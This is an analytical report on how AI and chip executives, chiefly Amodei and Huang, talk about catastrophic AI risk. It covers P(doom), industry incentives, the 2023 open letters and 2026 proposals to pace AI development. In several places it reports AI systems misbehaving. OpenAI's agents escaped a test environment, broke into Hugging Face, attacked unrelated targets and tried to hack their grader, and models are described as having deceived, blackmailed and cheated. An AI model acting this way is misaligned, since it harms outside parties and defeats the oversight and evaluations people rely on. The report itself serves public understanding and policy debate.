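# How technology executives answer questions about catastrophic AI risk

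## Who is being asked, and about what

For years journalists, legislators and conference audiences have asked the heads of AI and chip companies whether AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Their answers differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*.

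Taken literally, both men could be right. Huang's estimate of zero covers one extreme outcome over a few years, while Amodei's 25 per cent covers a vague outcome with no end date. Any comparison of executives' answers therefore has to consider what each speaker means and what his or her company sells.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In this debate, catastrophic risk usually means the chance that AI causes mass death, civilisation-scale damage or a permanent loss of human control. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most capable AI models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A bad factory explosion can cause harm on that scale.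 The harm must come from a single incident, and the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the kinds that count: expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or violent crime that the AI commits on its own, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. An executive can therefore accept that AI poses catastrophic risk as California defines it and still find talk of extinction absurd.

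The Californian list mixes two different routes to harm. In misuse, a person uses AI to help cause damage, for instance with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Loss of control can cause harm that nobody intended. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the report describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be very difficult.

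Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, mainly reduces the risk of losing control of the system. It helps much less against misuse, since a model that faithfully does what its user wants is more dangerous when the user wants a weapon. Companies therefore also filter requests and restrict who may use certain models. The risk people worry about most tends to go with the policy they favor. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from December 2024, gives the example of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who worries mostly about misuse and wants the United States to race China to the most advanced systems. People who worry mostly about losing control are more likely to want everyone to stop building them.

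Extinction is the extreme case, and either route could in principle lead there. Speakers use the terms loosely. Schmidt has spoken of an "existential risk" and then defined it as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which falls short of extinction. Speakers use "control" even more loosely. When the American television programme 60 Minutes asked Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai in April 2023 about the downsides of AI, he answered that humanity might lose control of the technology it is developing. The correspondent's voice-over then said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Obsolete could not tell whether the voice-over paraphrased something Pichai went on to say or was a guess, and neither could viewers.

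P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. It began as insider slang and spread to interviews in 2023. The number depends on what counts as doom, the time span, and whether the speaker assumes that someone builds very powerful AI. In 2023, for example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 per cent, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent. Either figure could be reported as his P(doom). Few executives spell out their assumptions as he did, so their numbers may differ more because they define doom differently than because some are more worried.

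### Who sells what to whom

The people answering these questions run companies that sell mostly to one another. For example, a law firm that subscribes to an AI drafting tool pays an application company, which builds products on models it usually did not train. The application company pays a frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which trains the most capable general-purpose models. The frontier company rents much of the enormous computing power it needs from cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cloud companies buy processors for their data centres, above all from Nvidia, which designs the chips that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Investors fund every stage, often years before the companies earn revenue.

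A slowdown in building more capable models would reach each of them differently:

- Chip suppliers would probably lose orders first, because every larger training run needs more processors.
- Cloud companies would rent out less capacity for training but keep their income from running the models that customers already use.
- Frontier AI companies could go on selling today's models, but they would wait longer for the next and more lucrative ones.
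- Application companies would lose little at first, since their products already run on existing models, though promised improvements would come later.
- Investors would see share prices fall wherever those prices assume fast growth.

The size of these effects would depend on what the companies slow and for how long. Nvidia's exposure is the best documented. Fortune (2024) reported that its chips are used both to train models and to run them, but that the company had optimised its most advanced chips for training. If bigger training runs stopped yielding gains, a competitor with chips better suited to running models could take business from Nvidia. The article is two years old and concerns a technical plateau, so its point applies only roughly to a deliberate slowdown. Nvidia's value has since grown from $3.4 trillion in December 2024, according to Obsolete, to $5.3 trillion in September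 2026, according to CBS News, making it the most valuable company in the world.

A frontier AI company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, none loses its position. The financial stakes for investors extend well beyond the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market and a record third of the country's wealth depended on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so potential shareholders are a new audience for what their chief executives say about danger.

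Several companies operate in more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains frontier models and puts them into its own search engine. Microsoft sells cloud services and has backed OpenAI. Fortune judged in 2024 that Google's and Meta's valuations depended less directly on frontier AI than those of companies that sell little else. It is therefore harder to tell what interest lies behind an answer from one of these firms.

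### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. It cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power behind them, and argued that this point had already come.

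More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) reported that when Pichai was asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered that this would mean little if others carried on, and that he saw no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved".

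Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a much shorter text. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words, says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the frontier companies signed. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, were near the top of the list. So were Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, DeepMind's chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and now leads Microsoft's AI work, also signed, as did Bill Gates and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI.

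Neither Musk nor anyone from Meta signed. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) notes that the organisers' press release pointed out Meta's absence. Meta's best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared the Turing Award with two of the most prominent signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) singled out his absence. CIO Dive found no names from Amazon. Huang, Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign either. Most of the prominent technology executives who signed worked for organisations whose main business was building AI models. The exceptions included Scott and a few other senior people at Google and Microsoft, and the China president of the hardware maker HTC.

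Two explanations could account for Altman signing the second text after rejecting the first. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended its brevity by saying that longer statements bury their message and give people small details to object to. Meyer's less charitable view was that the sentence promoted the power of the technology while avoiding any concrete action that could limit the signatories' options. Both explanations fit the facts, because the pause letter would have stopped OpenAI's next training run, while the statement committed nobody to anything.

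The subject drew wide attention again in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models at about the same time (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Late that month 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to make a slowdown possible, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.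 On the morning of 12 September Amodei called for slower growth in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour, Altman by lunchtime and Hassabis that evening, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Of the four, only Musk signed the 2023 pause letter. Berkowitz overlooks this in calling Musk's support a shock because he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Amodei's reversal is bigger, though he still holds that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. The four also left much unsettled, and Hassabis wrote that the "details need working through". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on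 their own.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A homeowner asks a roofer whether the new roof will last. "Twenty years, easily," says the roofer. Good and bad roofers would both say that, because a speaker loses little by making such a statement, whether it is true or false. Economists call this cheap talk. Now suppose the roofer signs a contract to repair any leak for free for twenty years. A roofer who knows the work is shoddy would lose money on that promise, so the signature gives the homeowner evidence that the words did not. The contract is a costly signal, an act or commitment that would leave someone who did not mean it worse off.

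Cheap talk can still be true, and the roofer may be honest. A costly signal shows that the speaker is sincere, but it doesn't prove he is right. An overconfident roofer would sign the same contract, and the roof could still leak. This applies to reassurance as much as to warning. The head of a chip company loses nothing on the day he says "0% chance", and Musk lost just as little by posting three words of agreement on X.

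Coxon's resignation is the clearest costly signal in the events of September. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Researchers who had earlier quit over safety, particularly at Google, left after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Coxon argued that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The signal is imperfect because he still owns shares in OpenAI, and an audience of 100 million has a value of its own. Still, giving up Anthropic shares in 2026 was expensive, which makes it less likely that he was saying something he did not believe.

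The chief executives' commitments are harder to classify. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be a sacrifice, but outsiders cannot easily tell it from a delay that suited the company for other reasons. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would see the whole episode as an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. He was asking them to show they were sincere by giving something up. Amodei had gone part of the way that morning by promising, whatever his rivals did, to let outside safety evaluators work inside Anthropic with badges and company laptops. That promise would start to hurt Anthropic if the evaluators found and reported a problem the company would rather keep private.

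## The case for warning about the technology while building it

Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and went on building AI, though the simplest thing a company can do if it worries that a product might cause a catastrophe is not make it. Of the three, Amodei has explained his reasons for continuing at the greatest length, in a series of essays on his website.

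### How much danger Amodei sees

Amodei's fullest account of the danger is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay from January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a data centre full of AI models as a country that appears around 2027 with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working at ten times normal speed. A national security adviser would worry that the country might have hostile aims of its own or hire itself out to terrorists, or that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put everyone else out of work or change the world so fast that it causes other harm. Amodei thought such a data centre could exist within a year or two, but that it might take considerably longer.

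On whether such models would turn against people, Amodei worries that models behave in strange ways and that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive. The worry doesn't depend on knowing beforehand what form the behaviour will take. To people who say that models only do what their makers train them to do, he answers that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He also rejects the stronger view that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power and destroys humanity. He thinks its supporters mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them fail.

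Many of the more pessimistic people thought Amodei had dismissed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of Amodei's essay but called its picture of the pessimists a straw man in places. Amodei had described some of them as "quasi-religious" and compared their language to science fiction, but neither description shows that they are wrong. He had also claimed that their argument relies on an unstated assumption that an AI would have one narrow goal. Mowshowitz replies that it doesn't, because power helps with almost any goal or mixture of goals.

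Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here. Amodei is right that theorists have a poor record of predicting how models behave, but if behaviour is that hard to predict, it is also harder to justify confidence that careful work will keep it safe. Amodei does take the danger seriously, and his reasons don't depend on the theory he dislikes. The two men differ mainly over how likely disaster is, and the essay does little to settle that.

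Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" doesn't settle the question either. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, interprets the remark as being about "our existence" and does not say when he made it. His own words could equally describe a dictatorship run with AI or a ruined economy, both of which were on his January list.

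Elsewhere he has described the risk in words instead of numbers. In January he wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and also that the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. In November 2026 he wrote that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small". That is consistent with his 25 per cent figure if the figure is a forecast of what people will actually do, in which case most of the 25 per cent comes from people choosing badly.

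### Why he builds it anyway

Amodei starts from the claim that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he called the technology's progress inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." If so, a worried company that stays out of the industry doesn't prevent powerful AI from being built and gives up its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic has made a similar argument about pausing alone, saying that it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion that is missing.

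The claim that others would carry on gives one company good reason to doubt that stopping alone would help. It is a much weaker reason for all of them to continue, since each company is one of the "others" its rivals cite. Sundar Pichai, for example, gave the same reason in 2023 for not telling Google's engineers to stop. The claim therefore supports a joint slowdown at least as well as it supports joining the race, and by September 2026 Amodei was asking for such a slowdown.

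Amodei (2026) next argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the size of the risk isn't fixed. He thinks it's wrong to picture building AI as rolling a set of cosmic dice, as people used to. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI may also be among the best defences against AI that somebody else builds carelessly. So he had to consider how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

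He is surely right that choices matter, but it doesn't follow that good choices make the risk small. A patient's chance of surviving an operation also depends on the surgeon, but the patient still doesn't know whether careful surgeons lose one patient in a thousand or one in three. Mowshowitz made this objection in his review of *Part 2* in December. He calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that doing the job well, with a moderate amount of added caution, makes the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, with barely any argument, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

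Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and he promises that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The second omission is more serious, because a company that intends to stop if AI can't be built safely needs to say beforehand what evidence would convince it of that. Otherwise, it can explain away each new incident as something to fix in the next model.

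#### The race to the top

The last part of the argument is that one careful company could make everybody safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", meaning that companies compete over good practice, not that they rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He says Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and tells the public about risks in detail, which helps outsiders oversee the industry. He adds that its good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices or lose recruits.

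Amodei says that when a candidate accepts a job because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell that to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

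The story is plausible, but it supports the strategy of the man telling it. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about. Dubach raises a bigger problem in *Two Anthropics*. The similarity between Anthropic's safety framework and those published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not mean that rivals copied it, because large companies facing similar pressure from regulators might have arrived at similar documents anyway. Dubach also expects rivals to copy less as Anthropic becomes a serious competitor for their revenue and contracts.

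The best evidence for the race to the top came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The race to the top explains that sequence better than most other explanations, though the alarming summer both companies had just been through may also explain it.

Even if rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also work faster to keep up with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without Anthropic, and that its example lowers this to 15 per cent. If competition from Anthropic also makes every company hurry, and this adds 6 percentage points, the chance becomes 21 per cent, slightly worse than without Anthropic. Whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk overall depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows.

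Amodei writes that a leader pulls others upward with more force, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he argues that its record vindicates the strategy overall. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues in response that if a company can set an example from second place, the case for pushing to the front and speeding everyone up is much weaker.

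### Why he now wants everyone to slow down

For years Amodei mainly asked lawmakers for transparency. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. Detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic backed laws such as California's SB 53, which make companies disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do in cyberattacks. He now wanted something like aviation regulation. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

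Those rules could block a dangerous model without slowing the industry. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei said that the industry had to slow down, and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Amodei wrote that this was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

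The other was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei was alarmed by how the agents behaved as a group. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He thinks the damage was minimal because the agents weren't capable enough to do worse. He worried that "in 6–12 months" a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under a single controller) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

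That warning is unusually specific for a chief executive, with a window from about March to September 2027. It is still hard to check, because he said what a swarm could be capable of, and he would not be proved wrong if 2027 passed without such harm. The harm he describes is economic. It would far exceed the threshold for a catastrophe under Californian law, but it is a long way from extinction.

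#### The three steps

Amodei calls his remedy pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is his example of who might do it. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
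2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would need government support, since competitors who jointly decide to slow down may break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

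Alongside the third step, he wants to keep advanced chips away from China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. These controls are meant to protect the American lead so that the United States can slow down without losing it. They also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Neither refusal was quite final. By the end of November, as Amodei noted, the White House had set up a hotline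 with China for reporting AI incidents and had endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluation.

Dave Karpf objects to the first step in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he says but accuses him of wanting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they wouldn't be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, but that if they earned a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

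The point about pay is good, and a law alone wouldn't solve the problem. The accusation about self-regulation is unfair, because the September essay already called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. Amodei is even blunter in *Part 2*, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

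#### Why not in 2023?

Amodei objects to the pause proposed in 2023 on the grounds that nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for signs of danger was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could now greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time improving the companies' operations and working on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

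This answer is decent for laboratory research but less convincing for politics. Amodei says pacing would also give society time for public deliberation, and in June he complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. Time for deliberation would have been useful in 2023 too. He could reply that lawmakers would have spent it writing rules for the wrong dangers. Perhaps they would have, but that is a guess about Congress and has little to do with what anyone could have learned from the models.

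### Five principles for a law

*Part 2* appeared on 30 November 2026, when the politics looked more promising. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that the Democrats, who were about to take control of both houses of Congress, wanted to pass an AI bill. Amodei offered an outline of what it should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the five parts:

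1. Companies must assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally. Waiting until they sell it would be too late.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it judges unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators with employee-like access work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before they use a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
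5. Companies must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models any further.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him calling this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's models can't do it but models in the near future might. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own, which is 14 days according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

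Amodei also wants the law to set a minimum standard. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the risk assessments would do much by themselves, because he can't see how to specify a report that a determined company would find difficult to game. The same doubt applies to the thresholds in the fifth principle, which won't slow anyone down unless someone other than the companies sets them.

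Other critics object to the outline for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes for pages about keeping AI under control but never discusses how to control the officials who could shut it off. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

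Amodei still rejects a ban or a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Only the first reason is about rivals, and a pause that included China would remove it. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Answering yes would mean that Amodei builds AI because he cannot get such an agreement, while answering no would mean that he would choose to build it even without rivals, and that "others will build it anyway" matters much less to his case than it seems to.

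### Ibrahim and Hassabis

Lila Ibrahim, now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, declines to estimate the odds of AI wiping out humanity. "It's not zero," she told Fortune in August 2026. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." Royle reports that she also doubts Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, because she thinks the technology is moving too fast for anyone to know what comes next.

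That is consistent, and more candid than a made-up number. But the listener learns little from it, because one chance in a million and one chance in two are both "not zero", and hardly anyone would treat them alike. Ibrahim does think the chance is high enough that it would be "irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". She recalls that during the rise of the internet and of social media, people made investment decisions without discussing what could go wrong. She says DeepMind should build the technology because reducing the risks and making the most of the opportunity "go hand in hand". They sometimes do, but the idea behind pacing is that past a certain speed, companies have to give up some of one for the other.

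Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now chairs it, emphasizes the benefits more. In a July 2026 essay, he compares the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in all areas, to the discovery of fire or electricity. He expects perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with new drugs, clean energy and possibly an end to scarcity. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes him as confident that people can solve the technical risks together, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". This resembles Amodei's claim that risk depends on choices, and both men give little reason for their confidence.

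Hassabis wrote that "experts disagree" about the size of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, was glad that Hassabis acknowledged this but annoyed that he glossed over how far apart the experts are. Soares said they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 per cent or at least 50 per cent. A reader who didn't know this could easily think the disagreement was about AI's effect on jobs.

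Hassabis had mildly favoured a slower pace for some time. In January 2026 he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of memory chips were holding the industry back, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". By July he was proposing that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown. Soares complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous, which is a little harsh, since a coordinated slowdown is at least a minimal plan.

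When Amodei published his own plan in September, Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment" and that the details needed work, as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. He then pointed to his standards body as if the two proposals were much the same. They differ on when companies should slow down. Under Hassabis's July proposal, companies slow down after the testers find something seriously wrong. Amodei thinks the industry already found such a problem in July 2026, when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

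## The case that doom is unscientific and safety is engineering

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei agree on more than the headlines about them suggest. Huang calls AI safety "paramount" and thinks a lab that can't contain its experiments should close. But he sees the danger as engineering faults that companies can find and fix before they sell anything, and he calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) collects several examples of him saying so.

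### Huang's answers during 2026

In January, Huang said on the podcast No Priors that highly respected people had done great damage by describing AI as a science-fiction apocalypse. He thought this didn't help the public, the industry or governments, according to Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia exigió al G20 regular la IA* (2026). In March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he discussed the influence in Washington of "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, which frustrated him. In April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a comparison between selling AI chips and selling nuclear weapons, Huang called the comparison "lunacy".

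He was milder in June. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026) reports that he saw a need for some government regulation and safety standards. He compared AI to the car, which people once portrayed as a killer of children, until towns built pavements and crossings and children stopped playing in the road. The comparison also supports concern about AI, because cars did kill children before towns made the streets safer.

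By July, Huang was telling Axios that science fiction shouldn't drive AI policy. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts that advice with the "0% chance" he gave CBS a few weeks later of the world ending by 2030. The two remarks are compatible, since a lab can lose control of a model without the world ending. In an interview that The New York Times published the following week, he gave labs much harsher advice.

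His position on new rules is less clear. On 2 September he told officials at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, "Don't regulate hypothetical, theoretical harm." Mint's *Tech CEOs, Trump administration ask G-20 to adopt pro-AI policies* adds that he thought better training methods were making AI safer than the Biden administration's proposed rules would have. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely". Two weeks later, at a meeting on AI that King Charles held in Scotland, he conceded that lawmakers should add new laws where existing ones fall short. The next day he told CBS News that he agreed with President Trump that the industry needs no additional guardrails. He then told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that he supported third-party safety auditors.

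Most of this is consistent if Huang wants governments to apply existing laws and add new ones only after something has gone wrong. The auditors are the exception, because their job is to look for harm that hasn't happened yet.

The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* quotes Nvidia's CEO as saying at the G20 meeting that "the single worst outcome" is for a country to fail to take advantage of AI and fall behind. That is only true if AI can't cause a catastrophe, so people who think it can will reject his advice.

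### Why he trusts engineering

Huang first challenges the evidence for doom. When Klein asked him about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys society, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes him calling the doomers' track record "literally horrible". His example was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists. Huang says that people who feared for the profession confused a task with a job. Software can read a scan, he argues, but a radiologist's job is to care for patients, and hospitals still need people to do that.

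Huang's estimate of 0 per cent is also a forecast, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He could argue more carefully that companies and governments should work on preventing agents from getting out of their test environments, because anybody can measure whether that has happened, while nobody can yet measure the chance of extinction.

Huang then says that AI is software. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he told Klein that a model is an algorithm with an objective and has no will of its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he therefore saw two faults that engineers could work on. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that one fault was in containment, because the testers hadn't isolated the agents properly. The other was in alignment, which Huang described as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

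The point about will matters less than it seems to. A chess program doesn't want to win, but it beats nearly everyone who plays it. Knowing that the agents had no desires would not have left Hugging Face any better off.

*Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Huang's remark at the King's meeting that nobody releases an omelette, a car or an aircraft engine before it's ready. He said companies should test AI products in sealed laboratories and delay any that aren't safe enough, which he called "good old-fashioned engineering". He also distinguished AI, a technology, from the products that companies build with it. On this view, healthcare and transport already have their own rules, so the regulators who know those fields can judge the products.

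Huang told CBS that American law already covers unsafe products and unauthorised entry into computer systems, and that the labs calling for regulation really want to escape those laws. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have."

He is right about antitrust law, which was one reason Amodei wanted government support for a joint slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that labs that had agreed to slow down faced an antitrust lawsuit within weeks. But the charge doesn't fit Amodei's position on product liability, since his November outline for a law keeps companies liable for carelessness.

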